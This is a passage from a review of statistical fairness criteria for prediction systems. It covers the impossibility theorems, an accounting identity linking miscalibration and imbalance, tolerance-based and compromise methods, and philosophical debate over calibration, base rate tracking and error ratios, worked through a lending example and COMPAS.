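Since the base rates differ, the bracket must be zero. Good borrowers and defaulters are therefore equally likely to score above any cut-off, which makes the score useless for predicting who will repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example with mortgages. One third of older applicants and one tenth of younger ones repay on time, and a bank shortlists 30% of each group. It also shortlists 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who don't, the same rates it would expect if it chose applicants at random.

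Suppose the lender wants both sufficiency and equal error rates at every cut-off. If the score is sufficient, the lender can relabel its values to make it calibrated. Equal error rates at every cut-off then mean that repayers have the same average relabelled score in each group, and so do defaulters. Calibration and these two equalities are the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, so the relabelled score must predict repayment perfectly.

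No score, not even a perfect one, can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency here. Sufficiency requires the relabelled scores to average 0.56 in A and 0.44 in B, because those are the shares who repay, but demographic parity requires the two averages to be equal.

Barocas and colleagues had already proved versions of all three conflicts, and they point out two limits. The first conflict depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose a lender approves 90% of people who will pay on time, 50% who will pay late and 10% who will default, regardless of group. If 40% of group A pay on time, 20% pay late and 40% default, while the shares in group B are 20%, 60% and 20%, the lender approves exactly half of each group. Its decisions are informative, and both criteria hold. The second limit is that equal error rates and sufficiency conflict only when both apply to the same score or the same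 decisions. A lender can publish a calibrated score and then equalise the error rates of its decisions by using different cut-offs for the two groups.

### Why no checklist is complete

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair while the groups' data differ. Even if an auditor chooses criteria that don't conflict, a system that meets all of them will fail another criterion that isn't on the list. This result holds even when base rates are equal, unlike the earlier theorems, which show that certain criteria cannot hold together.

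The simplest criteria take some function of a person's features and compare its average in the two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the lender's rule would approve a person with those features and 0 if it wouldn't. Two groups can have the same average on one function and different averages on another. If half of A earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000, while everyone in B earns $40,000, the groups have the same average income, but half of A and nobody in B earns more than $50,000.

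Smola and Smola prove this for any list of criteria by representing the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to the arrow. Even if every criterion on the list holds, the arrow has some length because the data differ, so a criterion that points along the arrow must fail. An auditor could add that criterion to the list and alter the features until it holds, but another criterion would then fail for the same reason, unless the groups' data had become identical.

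The theorem requires features that can take infinitely many values. The lender's score takes only three, so two tests are enough to check whether it has the same distribution in both groups: whether equal shares of each group score 0.2, and whether equal shares score 0.5. Even with richer data, a few well-chosen criteria can capture most of the difference between groups. Using the directions in which the data vary most, Smola and Smola needed 2 criteria to capture 90% of the squared difference between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a standard income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white Californians in census data.

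### Should anyone want identical data?

The conclusion that no list of criteria certifies fairness depends on a demanding definition of fairness, under which every comparison between the groups must come out equal. This requires their features to have identical distributions. Most people would not want this requirement applied literally. Applicants write their surnames on the form, so average surname length counts as a criterion, but a difference in it is no cause for concern. The average interest rate that the lender offers is also a criterion, and a lender that equalised approval rates but charged group B more would need to justify the difference. Mathematically, these are the same kind of failure. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters "depends on the application", and they recommend choosing criteria for the people whom a system affects.

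Identical features would also lead to errors. Any rule that used only those features would approve equal shares of A and B, which is demographic parity. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, note that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the gap in their base rates, which is 12 points for the lender. The gap can be much larger in medicine. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, and a diagnostic model needs features that reflect this.

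Parikh and colleagues tested the idea on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In some cases, they widened the gap in base rates by deleting positive cases from one group. In one set of results on a Dutch dataset, an ordinary model had a 30-point gap in selection rates and a 5-point gap in error rates. When the researchers made the model's internal features match across groups, the gap in selection rates fell to 1 point but the gap in error rates rose to 31. The chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 90% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%.

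Matching the features separately within each outcome worked much better on that dataset, with a 3-point gap in error rates and hardly any loss of accuracy. But it can also erase real differences between the groups. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, the model has to represent a severe case in that group the same way as a milder case in the other.

A person might still reasonably want a society in which the two groups have similar incomes or schooling. But that goal concerns the applicants' lives, and removing the difference from a model's features does nothing to achieve it.

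### The same conflict around 1970

Test theorists had found such conflicts decades before COMPAS. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, many psychologists studied whether admissions and employment tests discriminated by race. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single line for predicting grades from test scores was consistently too high or too low for one group. Her standard for an unbiased test is close to sufficiency. Robert Thorndike objected that a test could meet this standard and still select too few people from a group with a lower base rate. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group.

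In 1971 Richard Darlington restated these ideas as rules about how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. If the correlation is 0.2 between group and outcome and 0.5 between test and outcome, Cleary's rule requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 between group and test, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third rule, related to equal error rates, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a fourth, demographic parity, requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with the group. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later.

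By 1976 researchers had also defined equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal error rates. Then the work mostly stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell think one reason was that nobody could say when one criterion was preferable to another. Several of the researchers had concluded that the criteria expressed different values, and that there was no statistical basis for choosing between them.

### What the theorems rule out

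Many people now call these results "the impossibility of fairness". Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object that only a perfect balance of particular group statistics is impossible, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Fairness also depends on things that comparisons between groups can't measure, such as whether a tool makes too many mistakes about everyone or whether it serves a just purpose. Green and Hu also worry that the word "impossible" encourages resignation, as if every option were equally legitimate because none is perfect. They think the theorems show that there are no easy answers, but that right answers may still exist.

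The critics are right that fairness is not a statistical property, and the people who proved the theorems mostly agree. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". But the objection doesn't help someone who has good moral reasons to care about two of the criteria. A lender might think that good borrowers deserve the same chance of a loan in either group, and also that a score should mean the same thing for everybody. When those criteria conflict, the lender can't fully satisfy both, even though there is good reason to want each.

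The theorems show that if recorded base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the conflicting criteria will fail. An auditor who tests them all will therefore find a failure, so a failed criterion is not, on its own, evidence of prejudice or carelessness.

No particular gap is unavoidable. If the lender approved only applicants who score 0.8, predictive value would be 80% in both groups. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 21 points to 11, and the gap in true positive rates would rise from 11 points to 21. Some imbalance has to remain, but the lender can influence what kind and how much, so it cannot defend its current figures just by citing a theorem.

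The theorems also take the label as given. If the lender stopped counting B's 120 late payers as defaulters, the base rates would be equal and the proofs would no longer apply.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, extends the objection beyond the moment of decision. Base rates often differ because of earlier injustice, and the difference does harm because institutions penalise people who get an unfavourable decision. Green therefore wants reformers to reduce the inequalities that produce the difference and to make unfavourable decisions less damaging. These may well be better goals than any fairness criterion, but someone with 2,000 loan applications to process has to use the base rates that exist now. Green's argument is strongest on perfect prediction, which would let all the main criteria hold but would not guarantee justice. Courts that relied on a perfect predictor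 of reoffending would still jail a larger share of black defendants, partly because of conditions that discrimination created.

The decisions themselves may also change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose how to behave partly based on how an institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification. The institution first equalises its error rates by adding randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups behave well equally often. The base rates are now the same, so equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together. However, the same decision may need to have different consequences for each group, such as a larger fine for one group than for the other.

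## How much conflict remains and what loosens it

A lender that cannot satisfy every criterion needs to know how large the remaining failures must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show exactly how large in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, for any score that is calibrated overall, meaning that a share s of all applicants with a score of s repay. Such a score may still be miscalibrated within each group.

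### The accounting identity

The identity links two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration at a given score is the difference between the groups in the share of people with that score who repay. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, so repayers have one imbalance and defaulters another. Elzayn and Goldin add up each kind, giving more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and where both groups are well represented. They prove that

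net miscalibration + net imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

and call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

For the lender, a calibrated score s has an expected squared error of s(1 − s), which is 0.16 for scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and 0.25 for a score of 0.5. The average over all 2,000 applicants is 0.196. Group A makes up 56% of repayers and 44% of defaulters, a difference of 0.12, so the total is 0.196 × 0.12 = 0.0235.

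All of this is imbalance, because the score is calibrated in each group. Group A's average score is 0.0955 higher than Group B's, both among repayers and among defaulters. The weight on each gap is the share of applicants with that outcome multiplied by the two groups' shares of those applicants, which gives 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.1232. The two weighted gaps add up to the full 2 × 0.0955 × 0.1232 = 0.0235.

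The proof uses covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B, and let d be the difference in brackets above, which is 0.12. Splitting the applicants by score gives

Cov(Y, G) = net miscalibration + Cov(S, G)

because any link between group and repayment among people with the same score is miscalibration, and the score accounts for the rest. Splitting the applicants by outcome gives

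Cov(S, G) = net imbalance + Var(Y) × (m₁ − m₀) × d

where m₁ is the average score of all repayers and m₀ that of all defaulters. The last term is the part of the score gap that exists only because A has more repayers. Since Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × d, the two lines combine into

net miscalibration + net imbalance = Var(Y) × [1 − (m₁ − m₀)] × d

For a score that is calibrated overall, the mean squared error is Var(Y) × [1 − (m₁ − m₀)]. In the example, this is 0.25 × [1 − (0.608 − 0.392)] = 0.196.

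If both kinds of unfairness are zero everywhere, then either the error or d must be zero, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The identity also covers cases where some unfairness remains. Suppose the lender removes the imbalance by giving everybody a score of 0.5. That score is calibrated overall, but 56% of A and 44% of B repay, so all the unfairness is now miscalibration. The mean squared error also rises to 0.25, which brings the total unfairness to 0.03, over a quarter more than before. A change that doesn't affect the error can only convert one kind of unfairness into the other.

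### What fairness methods do to the total

Elzayn and Goldin tested this on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which cover US census incomes, credit risk in Germany and a Portuguese bank's marketing. They trained four types of model on each dataset, adding features step by step. The measured total stayed close to the predicted one and shrank as the models became more accurate.

They then applied nine variants of existing fairness methods from two open-source libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which made the total larger. Adding a penalty on imbalance to an ordinary logistic regression had the same effect, with heavier penalties reducing imbalance but increasing miscalibration. When the penalty covered only people with a positive outcome, the imbalance among people with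 a negative outcome also shrank in some datasets, but in COMPAS it grew until it changed direction.

A score can be unfair even when the total is small, because the sum is signed and opposite errors cancel. Suppose half of each group repays, but the model has more information about group A. Repayers average 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B, while defaulters average 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B. The total is zero, but repayers in B score 0.1 lower on average than repayers in A. Elzayn and Goldin state that they do not claim such offsets are morally acceptable. The identity also assumes overall calibration. They had to recalibrate every model to achieve this, and a score can lose its calibration when the population changes.

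### Better prediction

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements when there are two outcomes, since a smaller error means a smaller total. Suppose the lender starts collecting bank statements, which let it split the 400 applicants in each group who scored 0.5 into 200 who score 0.2 and 200 who score 0.8. The mean squared error falls to 0.16 and the total to 0.0192. The gap in average scores among people with the same outcome shrinks from 9.5 points to 7.8.

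The lender's decisions improve less evenly. It now approves only people who score 0.8, which is 600 applicants in A and 400 in B. The gap in false positive rates falls from 21 points to 13, but the gap in true positive rates rises from 11 points to 13. Someone who cares mainly about equal opportunity would consider the decisions slightly less fair under the better model.

Better prediction also has limits. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) points out that some uncertainty is irreducible, that small groups supply few examples to learn from, and that a model may be too simple to represent one group's patterns. If the lowest achievable error rate is 20% in one group and 5% in the other, the two rates can be equal only at 20% or higher. More data would help with small groups, but their members would have to disclose more information about themselves.

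### Small tolerances

Few organisations need their error rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ a little between groups, then counted the combinations of whole-number percentages that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The exact counts depend on the grid of percentages used, but the increase is large. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained even when base rates differed by almost 20 points.

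In the lending example, suppose the lender has money for only 440 loans. It lends to all 200 people in B who score 0.8 and holds a lottery for the other 240 loans among the 400 people in A with that score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 34.3% | 36.4% |
| False positive rate | 10.9% | 7.1% |

All three measures are within 5 points of each other. The lender loses nothing, because everyone who scores 0.8 is equally profitable on average. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that scarcity can make the criteria easier to reconcile, because a lender with few loans to give can restrict them to its best applicants.

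But the lottery puts some individuals at a disadvantage. An applicant who scores 0.8 is certain to get a loan in B but has only a 60% chance in A. The 5-point margin also allows a larger disparity than it might seem to, since A's false positive rate is still about one and a half times B's. ProPublica objected that COMPAS's false positive rate for one group was nearly twice the other's, and a ratio that large can fit within a small margin when both rates are low.

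Bell and colleagues also searched real data, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and US census records. For 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute, they could select a group of people that met all three criteria within a small margin. Base rates near 50% made this easier. In New York census data on travel time, they found suitable selections for list sizes from 5% to 55% of the sample, even though the racial groups' base rates differed by as much as 21 percentage points. In results from a German-language exam, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, and no selection met the criteria.

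These searches show only what is arithmetically possible, because the program that chose the people already knew everyone's outcome. A lender's model would have to predict outcomes from people's features, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that how to find models that achieve these results is an open question. They also show that dividing people by race and sex together usually widens the differences in base rates, which leaves fewer solutions.

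Tolerances also cannot be made arbitrarily small. Smola and Smola prove a lower limit for scores, equal to the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. The imbalance, added to the difference in how far the model over- or underestimates each group, must be at least this large. For the lender, the limit is 0.12 × 0.392, or 4.7 points, so no score with the same average error could keep both quantities below 2 points.

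### Outcomes with more than two values

Accuracy and total unfairness are tightly linked because a loan is either repaid or not. For outcomes with more than two values, Elzayn and Goldin prove a general identity in which total unfairness depends on where the errors fall. It is large if one group is concentrated at outcomes that the model tends to underestimate, and it can be zero even if the model is inaccurate.

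In a lending version of their example, a lender predicts what share of a loan each applicant will pay back, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally common. The model only separates applicants who will pay back more than half from the rest, so it predicts 0.75 for the former and 0.25 for the latter. One group makes up 90% of the people above the halfway point and 10% of those below it. Its members pay back 70% on average, against 30% in the other group. Within each half, however, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict how much that person will pay back.

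This score is calibrated in both groups, and it is balanced because people who pay back the same share always get the same score. Both properties hold even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups differ.

The example depends on a prediction that jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if one group's share of the population only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases, and if the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. The conflict can also return when the lender asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will pay back more than 80%. The calibrated scores for this question are 0.4 and 0. Among people who will not pay back that much, the average score is 0.34 in the group that pays back more and 0.03 in the other. The lender can therefore avoid the conflict only while it doesn't need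 to divide applicants into good and bad borrowers.

### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

A lender with a calibrated score can still equalise the error rates of its decisions by using different cut-offs for the two groups. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) look for calibrated scores that give equal error rates with one cut-off for everybody.

A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with a cut-off of c if, in each group, at least a share c of the approved people repay and less than a share c of the refused people would have repaid. The designer can then score each approved person with the repayment rate of the approved people in their group, and each refused person with the rate at which the refused people in their group would have repaid.

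The lender's cut-off is 0.4. Suppose a designer equalises the two groups' error rates by refusing 83 people in A who score 0.5, chosen at random, and approving 79 people in B who score 0.2. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 54%. In A, 67% of the approved people repay and 29% of the refused people would have repaid. In B, the figures are 55% and 20%. The decisions pass the test, so the designer can replace the original scores with these four repayment rates. A lender who sees only the new scores will then approve exactly the intended people, using the same cut-off for both groups.

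The method works by withholding information. The 79 people in B have a 20% chance of repaying, but they now share a score of 0.55 with much safer borrowers. The accounting identity still applies to the new score, whose mean squared error is about 0.218. The total has therefore risen from 0.0235 to 0.026, and the average imbalance from 9.5 points to about 10.6, so the scores are less equal even though the decisions are now equal.

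That may not matter if nobody uses the scores for anything else, but another lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would approve 717 people from A and nobody from B. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar can adapt their method to a range of cut-offs, but suitable scores are then harder to find and less accurate. They also look for the most accurate score that produces the intended decisions, and that score need not be as coarse as this one.

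On the COMPAS data, their method removed the racial difference in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also used a national US survey with more than 1,800 features to simulate a cautious lender. The outcome was whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. In this simulation, they required only equal true positive rates for people with and without education beyond secondary school.

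| Score given to the lender | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate, sensitive features omitted | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Requiring equal true positive rates slightly increased the lender's loss and reduced access to loans for creditworthy people with more education. Leaving out the sensitive features, a common approach to fairness, was worse for the lender and for both groups of creditworthy borrowers. Requiring calibration as well as equal true positive rates did not increase the lender's loss further.

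Predictive values still differ between the groups. A lender that cares more about closing this gap can use the method in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), which turns calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive value. Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, so some gap can remain, but it is at most twice the largest calibration error. If that error is 2 points, the gap is at most 4 points.

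### Compromising between criteria

Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, think designers should often satisfy several criteria partially. They note that courts usually balance conflicting rights and seldom give one absolute priority. Their algorithm makes three versions of each group's scores: a calibrated one, one that gives defaulters the same distribution of scores in both groups, and one that does the same for repayers. The user gives each version a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm then finds the distribution with the smallest weighted distance to all three versions, measured by how far the scores have to move, and shifts the original scores to match it.

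Zehlike and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, using a model that badly overrated one group and underrated the other. The false positive rates were 87% and 0%. Weighting the three criteria equally changed the rates to 56% and 6% and improved accuracy. But calibration alone brought the rates to 56% and 3%, so most of that improvement came from correcting an inaccurate score rather than from the compromise.

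On COMPAS the algorithm changed very few classifications, all of them close to the cut-off. Zehlike and colleagues thought the original model was so inaccurate that it would be better to abandon it, because it seemed "futile to change random guessing into fair random guessing". They cannot rule out that mixing the criteria might occasionally make all three worse, though they never saw this happen. Although the algorithm makes a compromise between the criteria precise, someone still has to choose the weights.

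### Changing what surrounds the decision

All these methods treat the applicants' circumstances and the consequences of a decision as fixed. Green wants to change both, and argues that such reforms are "not subject to the impossibility of fairness". For pretrial detention, one way to narrow the gap in base rates could be to improve access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. On consequences, Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

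Closing the gap in base rates would remove one of the theorems' conditions, so it solves the problem where it succeeds. The accounting identity shows that narrowing the gap also helps. If the lender's groups repaid at 53% and 47%, and its score were just as accurate overall, the total would be half as large. Equal base rates would still not guarantee equal error rates, because the model might have better information about one group.

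Another approach is to make decisions less harmful. If the lender offered a smaller loan to everyone it refused, its true positive rates for the full loan would still be 92.9% and 81.8%, but good borrowers would lose less when it misjudged them. The mathematical conflict would be just as large but would matter less. Green nearly concedes this, writing that without social hierarchies or decisions that worsen them, the impossibility "would not arise (or, at least, would not be so concerning)". Milder consequences might also change the base rates, as in Penn and Patty's model.

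Green also suggests responding to high risk with support instead of jail. That would be much better for defendants, but it would not always end the dispute about criteria. The hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied offered help, but it could not take everyone, and the way it chose patients was unfair. Unless there are enough places for everyone who needs one, someone has to decide whether equally sick people should have the same chance of a place in each group, or whether a score should mean the same thing in each group.

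So Green's proposal partly solves the problem and partly replaces it with the political question of what institutions should do to people they judge unfavourably. For pretrial detention, that question may well be more important. Green accepts that it brings its own conflicts, since people disagree about which inequalities are unjust and what evidence would prove it. If they find neither an unjust hierarchy behind the data nor a decision that makes one worse, they return to the ordinary fairness criteria under Green's procedure.

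## Moral arguments for and against each target

A lender that goes back to the ordinary fairness criteria still has to decide which one to give up when they conflict. Philosophers have mostly approached this choice by asking whether a system that fails a given criterion must be unfair. If so, the criterion is necessary for fairness, and designers have a strong reason to adopt it as a target. If not, a failure may still be a reason to investigate, but making the system meet the criterion won't necessarily make it fairer.

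### Calibration and the two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration within groups mainly by ruling out the alternatives. The paper lists eleven proposed criteria, then describes a prediction method that seems perfectly fair but violates all of them except calibration within groups.

Everyone in the example receives a biased coin at random, with a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, the algorithm uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method would do better on average. It still makes mistakes, because a coin with a 75% chance of heads lands tails a quarter of the time.

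Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Quantity | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
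| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of those two rates | 3 | 1 |
| Predictions of heads that come true | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that come true | 87.5% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Predicted heads for each actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row is a proposed fairness criterion, and the rooms differ on all ten because most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict than the coins in room B. But nobody does worse because they are in room B, since a person who took the same coin into room A would get the same score and prediction. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

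The example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but that alone is no reason to require it. Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that the same miscalibrated score is different evidence about people in different groups. If a score of 0.5 means a 60% chance of repayment in one group and 40% in the other, a lender who takes the score at face value underestimates the first group and overestimates the second. The lender could correct for this only by looking at each applicant's group.

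Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. Suppose the lender stops reading the forms from group B and gives everyone in B a score of 0.44. The score is calibrated, since 44% of the group repay. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the lender would refuse the whole group, including the 200 people who would have scored 0.8.

Like Kuppler and colleagues, Hedden separates predictions from the decisions based on them. A city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality could charge every driver the same congestion fee and cut taxes for low earners, rather than design a fee that does both. Similarly, a government could leave a fair algorithm unchanged and address inequality through reparations or different cut-offs, if such policies are politically possible.

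### What the rooms leave out

The obvious objection to the example is that race, unlike a room, has been a basis for oppression and influences both people's features and their behaviour. Hedden agrees, but the defence is that even one unrealistic counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness.

That is correct, but equal error rates might still be required, but only when the groups differ because of injustice. An example without injustice can't refute this narrower claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) take this kind of view. They think background injustice can give us reasons to care about a model's unequal performance, and that those reasons need not apply "in every logically possible world".

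The Oxford handbook chapter *Fairness* accepts calibration as a compelling measure of fairness, but argues that fairness has no value unless background institutions are just. Where they are unjust, it holds, other values of justice should come first. This seems too strong, because even in a very unjust society, a defendant has reason to object if a judge's tool exaggerates the risk posed by people of her race.

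Another difference is that each coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while a credit score comes from the behaviour of other people who resemble the applicant on paper. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) introduces a reply to Hedden, written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, in which they argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. If fairness to an applicant depends on which other people the lender compares her with, calibration has a problem too.

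### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Defenders of calibration often say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this is false, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives people a score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of some outcome. The table shows how many people with that score have the outcome in each of eight equal-sized groups.

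| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score 8, the average chance is 80% for both Black and white people, so the score is calibrated by race. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, scores 8. Her chance is 80% if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. The statistics alone don't determine which group gives the right probability for an individual, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

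Calibrating the score for more groups can't fully solve the problem, because any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated for the group made up of just the people it makes mistakes about.

Computer scientists have developed a partial remedy called multicalibration, which aims to calibrate a model within each of many overlapping groups. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* presents it as a way to make a model consistent with evidence from many reference classes. Multicalibration would catch the error about women in Hu's example. Hu replies that some groups will always remain miscalibrated, so multicalibration only approaches a solution. Hu adds that anyone who could work out the right reference class for each person would use that group's probability and wouldn't need calibration to make scores comparable.

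A defender of calibration could claim only that scores mean the same thing for each group on average. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to an individual. If a white woman's score overstates her risk because she is a woman, she gains little from learning that the average white person's score is accurate.

Hu's objection refutes the claim that two people with the same calibrated score must have the same chance of the outcome. It is less effective against a more modest defence of calibration, which is that if a score is calibrated by race, a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race has no reason to adjust the score for race. Calibration therefore removes one source of distortion, even if others remain. Hu allows that calibration might matter for other reasons, such as helping people look for unfairness. The reference class problem also affects rival fairness criteria, since they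 too rely on averages over groups.

### Base rate tracking

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) defends base rate tracking, a criterion Eva first proposed in 2022. The criterion requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The lender meets it because its average scores equal the base rates. Hedden's algorithm also meets it, with an average score of 0.5 in each room, so the coin example is no objection to base rate tracking.

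On this view, an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that a relevant difference between them justifies it, so the gap in scores should be no larger than the gap in base rates. Eva thinks it should be no smaller either, because if women reoffended much less often than men, predicting similar rates for both would be unfair to women. This second requirement is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that airports screen everybody's bags although passengers pose different risks, and many people would consider it less fair to search only the riskier passengers' bags.

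Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration because errors in the scores can average out. Hu discusses an example of Eva's in which an algorithm uses only credit scores to predict accident risk for drivers in four groups of equal size.

| Drivers | Accident rate | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

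Young and old drivers have the same average accident rate and the same average score, so base rate tracking holds. Calibration fails because a score of 5% corresponds to a higher accident rate among the young than among the old, and a score of 10% corresponds to a lower one. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair overall because these errors offset each other. Hu disagrees because credit doesn't predict risk among young drivers, yet the algorithm doubles the scores of those with bad credit. Hu's objection is convincing if fairness concerns individuals, since a young driver who pays too much for insurance gains nothing from another young driver's discount.

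Giving up calibration for this weaker criterion doesn't avoid the conflict with equal error rates either, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove. The reason is easy to see for average scores. Suppose that people who repay have the same average score, m₁, in both groups, and that people who default have the same average score, m₀. The difference between the groups' overall averages is then

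(p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

Base rate tracking requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal p_A − p_B. When base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must therefore be 1, which happens only if everyone who repays scores 1 and everyone who defaults scores 0.

### Equal error rates as a sign of unequal concern

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the emphasis on what scores mean is a mistake. Predictive accuracy helps us decide what to believe, but fairness mostly concerns what we do, which also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In one example, a bat gets into a house and a doctor recommends rabies treatment for a baby who is very unlikely to have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting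 an innocent person is by far the worse mistake.

Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. If the ratio differs, the designer may be weighing the two kinds of error differently for each group. On ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if someone worried more about releasing dangerous people when the defendants were black, and more about jailing harmless people when they were white.

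According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat error ratios that differ between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

But the ratio can mislead. It is 8.9 in group A and 2.4 in group B, though the lender values repayments and defaults identically in both and uses one cut-off. The ratio also depends on the base rates, as Hellman recognises, and on how many people in each group are easy to classify. In Hedden's example, it differs between the rooms even when their base rates are equal. The lender's cut-offs and the costs behind them are better evidence of how much it cares about each group, if an auditor can see them.

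Hellman claims only that unequal ratios suggest unfairness, especially towards a group that has been mistreated in the past. They might result from biased data or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate model, which may need to use race to interpret other information. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants.

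Hellman's distinction between belief and action is also less clear than it first appears. If group B's scores are 10 percentage points too low, a lender with a cut-off of 0.4 in effect requires a 50% chance of repayment from B, so an error in belief becomes a stricter rule for one group. Long, whom Hu quotes, makes this point in a paper arguing against equal false positive rates.

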